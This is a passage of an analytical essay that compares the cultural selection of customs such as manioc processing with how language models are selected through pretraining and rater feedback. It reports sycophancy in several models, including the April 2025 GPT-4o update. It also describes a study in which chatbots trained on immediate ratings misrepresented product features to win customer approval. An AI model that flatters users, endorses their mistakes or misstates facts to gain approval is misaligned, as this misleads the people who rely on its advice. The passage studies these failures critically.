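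A longer episode in Henrich's own book gives more reason to doubt that selection is reliable. He writes that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the South American methods of processing it. The plant spread widely because it grows well in poor soil. Yet hundreds of years later, people had not consistently reinvented the methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning remained a serious health problem in Africa. If illness reliably eliminated bad ways of preparing manioc, it should have eliminated more of them in four centuries.

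### When whole groups disappear

Copying can't remove a harmful custom that everybody in a village shares, because there is no healthier household to copy, but competition between groups could. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate how fast this happens. In the highlands, fighting between clans fairly often ended with one of them ceasing to exist. According to Henrich (2004), they calculated that a custom that benefits the group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through all the groups, which is 20 to 40 generations of 25 years each.

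In this research, a clan can go "extinct" even though most of its members survive. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that most members of a defeated clan lived and fled to other groups, which took them in. The clan's customs could still vanish, because newcomers tend to adopt the customs of their hosts. Richerson and colleagues also concede that the New Guinea records contain little about which customs helped the winners. The estimate shows how quickly a beneficial custom could spread this way, without identifying a custom that did.

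They consider the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, a more informative case. The two peoples lived in similar country and had the same technology, but Nuer marriage payments supported a larger tribal system, so the Nuer could put more men into a fight. For roughly a century from about 1820, the Nuer expanded by killing, driving off or absorbing the Dinka. This is selection by a real outcome, and it favoured customs that produced large fighting forces. It would have done so even if those customs had made everyday life somewhat worse.

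Henrich thinks the slowest kind of group selection is the gradual replacement of one people by another with more children, as when early farmers displaced foragers over millennia. The fastest is probably imitation of prosperous neighbours, which can take decades or centuries. It shares the weakness of all copying, because outsiders can see that their neighbours are prosperous but have to guess why.

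A custom that benefits a group may develop without competition between groups. Glowacki and co-authors (2017) propose that rules largely reflect how well competing parties within a society can enforce what suits them, and that much culture that serves the group can arise this way. If so, a rule may be widespread because the people who gain from it can punish those who break it, and harm to people with little power would do very little to remove it.

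Small groups also lose good customs by accident. Boyd and colleagues describe the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost many of their older, knowledgeable members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but did not know how to make them, so they went without for about forty years while their numbers fell. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in the 1860s, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. So the fact that a group lacks a practice is only weak evidence that anyone tried it and was harmed by it.

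The economist Robin Hanson thinks that selection between groups matters a great deal for norms, and that it has become much weaker. In *Cultural Network Structure* he argues that norms and status markers evolve in a healthy way only if cultures vary enough, face strong enough selection pressure, and do not change too fast from within. Elsewhere he argues that all three conditions have worsened in the modern world. Many small peasant cultures once lived close to subsistence, and famine, disease or conquest regularly destroyed some of them. Rich societies now share much of their culture and change their norms quickly, and a society whose norms turn out badly can remain comfortable for a long time.

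His evidence in that essay is partly an analogy with biology, which is suggestive at best. He notes that more of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats such as rivers and coral reefs. The argument is much stronger for some customs than for others. One household can copy a neighbour's way of drying flour, but it can't adopt a new norm about marriage by itself, so norms depend more on competition between groups. If Hanson is right about norms, one that has lasted since 1950 has been tested far less than one that lasted from 1550 to 1625, although both have survived 75 years.

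### Harms it could register and harms it probably missed

In the study's *Electronic Supplementary Information*, Henrich and Henrich imagine a place with twenty foods besides the local staple, ten good and ten bad. Eating a bad food makes a person slightly less likely to be copied. Over the generations, people come to avoid all ten bad foods, except when learners make mistakes, which are more common for foods that do only a little harm.

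Suppose we extend the example so that in each generation a share *m* of the learners who would have avoided a bad food start eating it by mistake, nobody makes the opposite mistake, and people who eat it are less likely to be copied by a proportion *s*. The share of people who eat the food settles at *m*/*s*, where the mistakes and the copying balance. If *m* is 1 percent and *s* is 10 percent, a tenth of people eat it. If *s* is 2 percent instead, half do. If *s* is no larger than *m*, copying can't offset the mistakes and eventually everyone eats it.

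The penalty here is how much the harm changes whom people choose to copy, which can be much smaller than the harm itself. A root that causes vomiting the same evening carries a large penalty, though selection between people is probably unnecessary because the cook will change her method. Poisoning that kills small children also carries a large penalty, because the families that cause it have fewer children left to learn their customs. Losing a few points of intelligence, or having a slightly higher risk of cancer at 65, would barely change anyone's standing in the village, so the penalty is small.

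*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (2021) reviews comparative studies which found that traits tied to the physical environment, such as technology, change more slowly than traits tied to social structure. The review suggests that natural selection may act directly on the environmental traits, while several versions of a social trait may work about equally well. However, people may also keep a tool the same because it is hard to make, so slow change is ambiguous evidence of selection.

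Copying elders can screen out a harmful habit even when the harm is delayed. The Fijian women who learned from elders were copying people who had lived a long time, and a habit that tended to kill at 50 would be less common among women of 70. But this works only if households differ in the habit. If a whole village eats badly processed manioc, the elders ate it too, and a swollen neck looks like an ordinary part of growing old. Only a comparison with another village would reveal the harm. If nobody makes one, competition between groups has to remove the custom, which by the New Guinea estimate takes centuries. Many people in Africa who ate manioc for generations seem to have been in roughly this position.

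Selection probably also failed to remove customs that harm people other than those who keep them, such as neighbours downstream or family members whom nobody would copy. A rule that exhausts young wives can last indefinitely if the older women everyone admires no longer do the work.

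## What is selected when a model learns to predict text

A custom survives or disappears partly because of what happens to the people who keep it. In pretraining, the model only predicts text that somebody has already written, and nobody acts on its predictions, so they can't help or harm anyone.

### What the loss rewards

The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p* over the training text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

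Suppose the training text contains a hundred sentences that begin "In the wet season, keep your flour in". Seventy continue with "sacks" and thirty with "tins". Suppose also that flour goes mouldy in sacks and stays dry in tins. If the model gives "sacks" the probability *q* and "tins" the rest, its average loss on that word is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

| Probability of "sacks" | Probability of "tins" | Average loss |
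|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.64 |

The loss is lowest when *q* is 0.7, the share of writers who recommended sacks. A model that favoured tins nine to one would give much better advice, but its loss would be more than two and a half times as high. Every number in the table would be the same if tins spoiled the flour and sacks kept it dry.

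This is a general property of the loss. Statisticians call such a loss a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true frequencies. Shalizi writes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that fitting language models is an attempt "to reproduce the distribution of text in the training corpus".

So Trask's claim that training checks a model's guess "against the world" is true of pretraining only if the world means what people have written. The claim is strongest for text that records events as they happen. To predict the next entry in a rain gauge log, a model has to predict the rain, and a false belief about the weather will raise its loss. But even this tests a belief rather than advice, because nobody used the model's forecast to make a decision, such as when to plant a field.

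### Whether prediction favours the truth

A model might still come to prefer true statements if they were easier to predict than false ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49 percent, which shows no preference for the correct solution. Larger models, up to about three billion parameters, showed the same contrast.

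In one exception, the models somewhat favored correct solutions over ones with a false rule that affected only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov can't explain why. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text. Still, the overall result is discouraging for advice about food and health, because people often make consistent mistakes on these subjects by copying each other. When solutions based on a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, Krestnikov's models preferred the false solution in 90 percent of pairs.

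A model can also be right more often than the text it learned from if it always outputs its most probable answer. Suppose 40 percent of writers give the right answer and the other 60 percent split evenly among six wrong ones. The right answer has four times the probability of each wrong one, so the model gives it every time. This works like a vote in which the largest group wins, so the method helps when the people who are wrong disagree with each other. In the flour example, where they agree, the model would recommend sacks every time.

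Predicting text also produces errors that no writer made. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a model to text leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. The clearest case is a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of days one village leaves its manioc to stand may be similar. If only one anthropologist recorded it, once, a model has little to infer it from and may produce a plausible number instead.

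### Outcomes at second hand

Training text nevertheless contains a lot of information about outcomes. Investigators write reports after accidents, and medical researchers publish what happened to patients who took a drug and to those who didn't. Dufour's cyanide measurements are in print, along with descriptions of the Tukanoan method. People also tend to recommend what worked for them and stop recommending what didn't.

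*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) reports that the name of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a journal that combines the results of medical trials, appears 144,493 times in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. A model trained on that text learns from trials that tracked whether real patients recovered.

How often people write a piece of advice can covary, in the Price equation's sense, with how well the advice works. Writers and their readers create that covariance before training begins, and pretraining passes it on to the model more or less accurately.

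People often don't record failures, though. A household that lost its flour may have told only its neighbours, and anyone the advice killed couldn't report it. Advice can also be common because it is amusing or helps to sell something. If a thousand websites copy one article, and the developer doesn't remove the duplicates, the article counts a thousand times even if its author never tried the method.

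Text also separates customs from the places where they worked. The person who teaches a pregnant woman on Yasawa to avoid moray eel eats fish from the same reef she does. A reader on another coast might get the same rule from a model, but the dangerous fish there may be a different species that nobody has written about. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), calls generative AI a "Lore Laundering Machine". The phrase fits because the reader gets the lore without any sign of where it came from or who tested it.

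Farrell and Shalizi explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that fitting a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in uncommon cases. These include small groups of people and anything really new, and the model may give no sign that a case is unlike the data it was fitted to.

### Inheriting a tested method and being tested

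A model that accurately repeats the two-day rule for manioc gives its users the benefit of whatever testing the rule has had, but trillions of training steps don't test the rule any further. In the same way, a photocopy of a drug trial report is as good as the original for learning what happened to the patients, but making ten thousand copies doesn't add any patients to the trial.

Even this inherited support can disappear when a model combines pieces from several sources. Brinkmann and colleagues describe how the image generator DALL·E drew a convincing armchair in the shape of an avocado when asked for one. People have made armchairs for centuries, but nobody had tested that design by sitting in it.

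Untried combinations matter more for advice. Suppose ten villages each have a safe five-step method of preparing manioc, and any village's version of a step can replace any other's. There are 100,000 possible methods, of which people have tried ten. One village may soak the root briefly because it boils the root for a long time, while another soaks it for days and hardly boils it. A method that combined the first village's short soak with the second's short boil could poison people, even though every step in it has a long history of safe use.

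When a cook combines methods in a new way, she feeds the result to her family, and her neighbours can see how the family does before copying her. A model's new combination reaches the reader without that trial, unless somebody has written about the same combination.

### Shalizi's account of mechanized tradition

Shalizi develops the idea of inheritance furthest, in his March 2026 talk, where he calls generative AI mechanized tradition. He argues that these systems retrieve and synthesise information, and can produce new text because they have learned formulas, meaning templates, genres, stereotypes and other recurring patterns. He counts such formulas as traditions, including the stock phrases of oral poets and the standard layout of scientific papers.

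In the talk, Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a living person and dies with her, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in symbols, habits and chains of reasoning. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people can learn even though they could never have invented it. Shalizi argues that a language model gives its users access to intellect, or at least to the part that is online.

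Shalizi writes in the slides that "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself", and he thinks this has real advantages. But a tradition can save people thought without having been tested, and his argument doesn't depend on the formulas having worked. Horoscopes and surgical manuals both follow traditions. Trask uses the comparison with tradition as a reason for trust, whereas Shalizi's version leaves open which traditions deserve trust.

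Shalizi also points out that people absorb a tradition through practice and can't pass on everything they know, so only what stays relevant survives. Models learn the tradition's outward forms, possibly without its underlying structure. So it seems a model can preserve advice that practitioners have abandoned, as long as the old pages are still online. He also denies that generative AI is original, problem-solving intelligence. That claim is much harder to defend for models later trained with reinforcement learning, but his account seems right as a description of what pretraining provides.

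### Common myths and outdated medicine

The 2022 benchmark TruthfulQA showed that the models of the time repeated falsehoods common among people. Newer models do better on well-known myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 popular claims, including the claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8 percent of them, and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. The comparable results for people were 51 and 63 percent.

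The test may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because every claim was false, so a model inclined to answer "false" would do well, and the claims come from a well-known book that debunks them. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the training text may have contained more refutations than endorsements, but they couldn't check because most developers don't disclose it. The models had certainly learned both sides. When the researchers had a model write a passage defending each myth and then supplied that passage with the question, GPT-4o's acceptance of the myths rose to 41 percent.

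Medicine is a harder test, because the better evidence is often newer and fewer people have had time to repeat it. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions on which a later Cochrane review had changed the verdict of an earlier one. Eight models gave the outdated verdict between 32 and 41 percent of the time, but there were only three possible verdicts, so guessing would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. Their study of OLMo's training text is more informative, because it found that the titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

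*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 721 questions to distinguish outdated knowledge from guessing. Each question offered the current guideline's answer, an outdated guideline's answer, two plausible answers that matched neither, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 71 percent of the time, the outdated one 15 percent, and the two false ones together only 3 percent, so its wrong answers had usually once been official advice. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date a model's training text ended. Guan and colleagues think newer guidance may be rarer in that text. The models did much worse when asked what an old guideline had recommended, so they had not simply learned the older guidelines in place of the newer ones.

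Giving a model the new evidence helps but doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with text from the guideline that revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98 percent of the revisions and gave a clinically correct answer 92 percent of the time, but fully applied only 78 percent of the revisions. Outdated knowledge from pretraining probably explains only a small part of these failures. In the small model they examined most closely, about 6 percent of answers kept outdated content, while omissions and missing qualifications were common.

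All four studies tested models that had been trained further after pretraining, so they can't isolate the effect of pretraining as Krestnikov's experiment does. Together, they suggest that models are good at rejecting a falsehood once many people have written against it, but less reliable when the stronger evidence is recent.

### How developers choose the text

Developers train on only part of the text they collect, and their choices change what is common in the training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one standard set of rules for cleaning web text kept 13 percent of it. Developers often add a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that such classifiers improve models' test results, largely by removing bad pages and less by making the remaining text resemble the high-quality examples.

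When a classifier filters training text, the pages that count as high quality are those it has learned to score highly. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines classifiers meant to find educational pages. They learn from another language model's ratings, and rewording a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training text. A villager's plain account of how her flour lasted through three wet seasons could therefore score lower than a polished article by someone who has never stored flour.

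Developers also decide how often to repeat each page and how much to take from each subject. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers repeated higher-scoring pages more often, after trying the method on models with one billion parameters. To compare mixtures of subjects for the same family, they trained a "swarm" of small models on different mixtures and looked for the best performance on later tasks (*Olmix*, 2026). Training a full-sized model on every candidate mixture would cost too much, but *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) warns that small models only approximate how the large model will behave.

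Choosing a data mixture this way is selection in a fairly literal sense, since the mixtures vary and developers keep the ones that give a small model the best test scores. If a test includes medical questions whose answers rest on good trials, patients' outcomes can influence the choice of text, again indirectly. A mixture full of bad advice about flour would not score worse for it unless the tests included questions about flour.

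## What is selected when people rate the answers

A model that has only been pretrained gives each piece of advice about as often as people have written it. Training on rater approval changes those proportions. If raters like answers that recommend storing flour in tins, the model will recommend tins more often, even if most writers recommended sacks. Whether this helps someone storing flour depends on why the raters liked those answers.

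### From a choice between two answers to a changed model

Suppose she plans to keep her flour in sacks through the wet season and asks whether she can. The model writes two answers. Answer A calls sacks a sensible traditional choice and adds a tip about folding the tops. Answer B warns that the flour will probably go mouldy and tells her to buy tins. A rater reads both and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, on many kinds of questions.

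They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*, so that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). To fit it, they adjust the reward model's parameters to lower the average of −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs. If 70 percent of raters prefer answer A, the best fit puts its score above B's by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If 90 percent prefer it, the gap is about 2.2. Only gaps matter, so adding five points to both scores would change nothing.

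The gap depends on the share of raters who prefer one answer, whatever is at stake. If 70 percent of them preferred one of two birthday poems, the gap between the poems' scores would also be 0.85. An answer that could poison a family gets a much lower score than a safe one only if most raters notice the danger.

In the last step, these scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. To limit reward hacking, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

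average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. A larger β means a weaker penalty, so training changes the model more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this solution.

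Suppose the model starts out giving answers A and B equally often. The table shows how often it gives A after training.

| Strength of training, β | If 59% of raters prefer A | If 70% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 70% |
| 2 | 67% | 84% |
| 5 | 86% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99.9% |

Pretraining would lead the model to recommend sacks only as often as writers did. Training on approval can make it recommend them almost every time, even if only a modest majority of raters liked that answer.

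Nobody tests the advice by storing flour. The rater chooses a minute or so after reading the answers, and the flour would take weeks to spoil. Her choice depends both on how well she expects the advice to work and on how she reacts to reading it. Answer A is more pleasant to read for somebody who was hoping to use sacks.

### When approval rewards agreement

Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that training on a fixed reward changes the average of any behaviour *g* by

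Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / mean e^(β*r*)

with both terms taken over the answers the starting model gives. This is the Price equation with e^(β*r*) as the weight *w*. If *g* is 1 when an answer agrees with a user's mistake and 0 otherwise, training makes such agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake has few such answers to favour, so it changes little.

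Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, sometimes as a tentative suggestion and sometimes as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers then drew several answers from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen answer more likely to repeat the mistake on prompts where endorsing it had scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the others.

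So the truthful answer got more approval on most of these prompts, but the false one did on a large minority. The share may differ in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers.

The human choices behind reward models show only a modest preference for agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of these choices. In a set from Anthropic, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time. The figure is the same for Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers to their own questions, but only about 52 percent for Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

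Much of this preference was also for agreeing with users who were right. But on false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they are likely to share any misconception in the question. The contrast fits this conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

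These results are evidence against the view that raters simply like flattery. They don't show that the problem is small, because the table's middle column starts from the same 59 percent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the choices, so it is unclear how much flattery such training would produce.

### Shopping advice before and after the purchase

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what changes when the rater learns the result before rating the answer. In their main task, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products of one type, such as televisions. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features, some listed as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

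The researchers use a score they call true utility to measure how well the customer does. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest cost $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer in training. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy, and chose the shop whose service it preferred. In one version it chose the shop right after the conversations, while in the other it was first told whether its purchase had the required feature. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train two much smaller models as chatbots.

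One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. At least 71 percent of them must have bought something without the feature they required. The same model trained on hindsight feedback had a lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a true utility of 0.18. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table did not specify that television's resolution. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the suitable one at $1,438. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed a similar pattern.

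They then recruited 200 people and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

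| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically the same, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did find one for the other chatbot. Selecting on immediate satisfaction seems to have weakened its connection with the outcome, much as smell becomes useless for judging flour once the musty flour has been thrown out.

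The study asked real people to make hypothetical purchases. They spent about five minutes on it and had no use for the televisions, so the regret figures measure how people judge a result after they learn it, rather than how they feel after losing their own money. The ratings used in training came from a language model. As a check, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model on all ten.

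### Why simulated hindsight helps, and its limits

A customer who rates a chatbot right after talking to it has to guess how the television will turn out. Most of what she knows about the television came from the chatbot, so the chatbot can get a better rating by making her more optimistic. In the hindsight version, the result comes from a simulation that doesn't use the chatbot's claims. The chatbot can still influence what she buys, but it can't get a better rating by claiming 8K resolution that the television lacks.

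Training on hindsight feedback can work even when the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the errors. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the small model they were training instead of a large one, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On tests of whether a chatbot makes things up, chatbots trained only on shopping conversations averaged 0.50 with hindsight feedback and 0.43 with immediate ratings.

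The shop is unusually easy to simulate, however, because a table lists the facts about each television, and there is no such table for the woman's flour. If the simulator learned from text in which most people recommend sacks, it may predict that flour in sacks stays dry, and the rater will approve of answer A in hindsight too. Simulated hindsight removes the reward for misleading the rater about consequences that the simulator can predict, but it can't reveal a consequence that nobody has recorded.

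Liang and colleagues also report a failure that could also happen with real outcomes. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers available had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so nothing seemed wrong. People usually don't see what would have followed from a better choice. In another version, the simulation also revealed the facts about the products the customer hadn't bought.

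The number of steps simulated also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if future benefits are discounted by a factor γ at each step, stopping after *N* steps misses at most a share γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference between two courses of action. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, which is already a steep discount, thirty days of hindsight could still miss up to 73 percent of that difference.

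Simulated hindsight is a stand-in selector by the definition used here, because nobody has followed the advice. It is probably a better stand-in than immediate approval when the simulator knows the relevant facts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers.

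The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up data probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

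Before release, OpenAI's standard tests showed nothing alarming, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

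A user's rating is sometimes closer to a real-world outcome than a hired rater's choice, because the user may act on the answer. A user who clicks thumbs-down because the suggested code crashed is reporting an effect. But someone who is told that quitting her job is brave can click thumbs-up that evening, months before she knows how it went. A reward built from these clicks counts both kinds of rating in the same way.

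The withdrawal was a kind of selection among whole versions of the model. It took only a few days because staff and users could recognise bad behaviour by reading the answers. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions measuring what happened to people who had acted on those answers. A version that gave subtly bad advice in a pleasant, balanced tone would probably have stayed in use much longer.

### Flattery in later models

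*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than the people did. They also did so in 51 percent of disputes in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

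In one of the study's experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one less inclined to take their side. Those who talked to the flattering model became about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted that model more, and Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper reports that they also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. If repairing the relationship is the better outcome, then higher approval went with worse outcomes here, and selecting on approval makes outcomes worse. The experiment measured intentions, though, and some participants may have been right about their conflicts.

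OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, partly by adding a training reward aimed directly at reducing it, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes. In early tests with live traffic, OpenAI measured 69 percent less sycophancy than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less among paying users. An outside audit by Kirgis and colleagues, cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), found that the average intensity of overt praise in the ChatGPT app fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Developers can evidently reduce flattery through training once they measure it, although the new reward still judges the text of an answer.

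Subtler forms of sycophancy remained common in 2026. Klem and Peters described personal conflicts to four models and counted how often the models validated the user, softened their criticism, accepted the user's framing, or told both sides of a conflict that they weren't at fault. Across these measures, the rate in the consumer apps was 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 61 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82 percent for ChatGPT-5.3. Some of this is ordinary tact, which can be good for people, but telling both sides that they are blameless is harder to defend.

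Training on approval can't explain all of these rates. When Klem and Peters accessed the models through developer interfaces, the rates were 10 to 18 percentage points lower than in the apps for three models and 8 points higher for DeepSeek. They suspect that the apps' built-in instructions to be warm contribute, but their study couldn't test this.

Models also vary widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't, so this tendency is not an inevitable result of using raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, and the share of answers that agreed ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the share for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for the older GPT-4o Mini.

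### Raters who know what happened before

The strongest objection is that many raters know a lot about outcomes. A woman who has stored flour through twenty wet seasons would reject answer A because she has thrown out mouldy sacks. A doctor who rates medical answers has seen patients recover or get worse, and has read about trials on thousands more. These raters judge an answer before anyone acts on it, but they draw on what happened when people acted on similar advice. In the Price equation's terms, their approval is a proxy that covaries positively with good outcomes.

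This reply is right for a lot of advice. The GPT-4o case supports it, since the expert testers' vague unease was a better guide than ordinary users' approval.

The strength of the covariance depends on what the expert has been able to observe. Someone who stores flour finds out within weeks whether it has spoiled, and does so every year. A Tukanoan cook has as much experience with manioc, but she couldn't learn from it whether a shorter wait is safe. A chemist who has measured the cyanide would be a better judge of that, even if she had never baked. Experience gives an expert knowledge of outcomes only if she saw the results or read someone else's record of them.

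The new case also has to resemble the old ones. The woman with twenty seasons of experience may know nothing about a new kind of plastic bag and still have a confident opinion about it. Raters also have to be able to tell from the text whether an answer is safe or harmful. A doctor can spot a wrong dose, but she can't see that a particular patient will misread the instructions.

Training also changes the answers that experts judge. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers a model gives about flour would cause harm, and an expert recognises 18 of them. If training eliminates those 18, the harmful share falls from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. But the expert can't tell the remaining two from good answers. If they are more confident or better written than the good ones, further training on the expert's approval will make them more common.

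For an update released in October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising and responding to distress in conversations. It reports that answers then fell short of the desired behaviour 65 to 80 percent less often. The experts' input probably made the answers safer, since clinicians know a lot about which responses help. But the figure measures how often answers met a standard the company had set, and doesn't show how the people in those conversations were doing a month later.

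### AI judges and written principles

Developers increasingly use a language model to rate answers, often giving it a written list of principles or a scoring guide. This is cheaper than hiring people, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules could avoid human raters' biases. The model can also draw on far more written evidence about outcomes than any one person has read.

An AI judge can pick up a bias towards sycophancy from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with each guide, and again with a guide that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps,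 models trained with the original guides agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained with the opposite guides. The gap was small but had grown steadily during training. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

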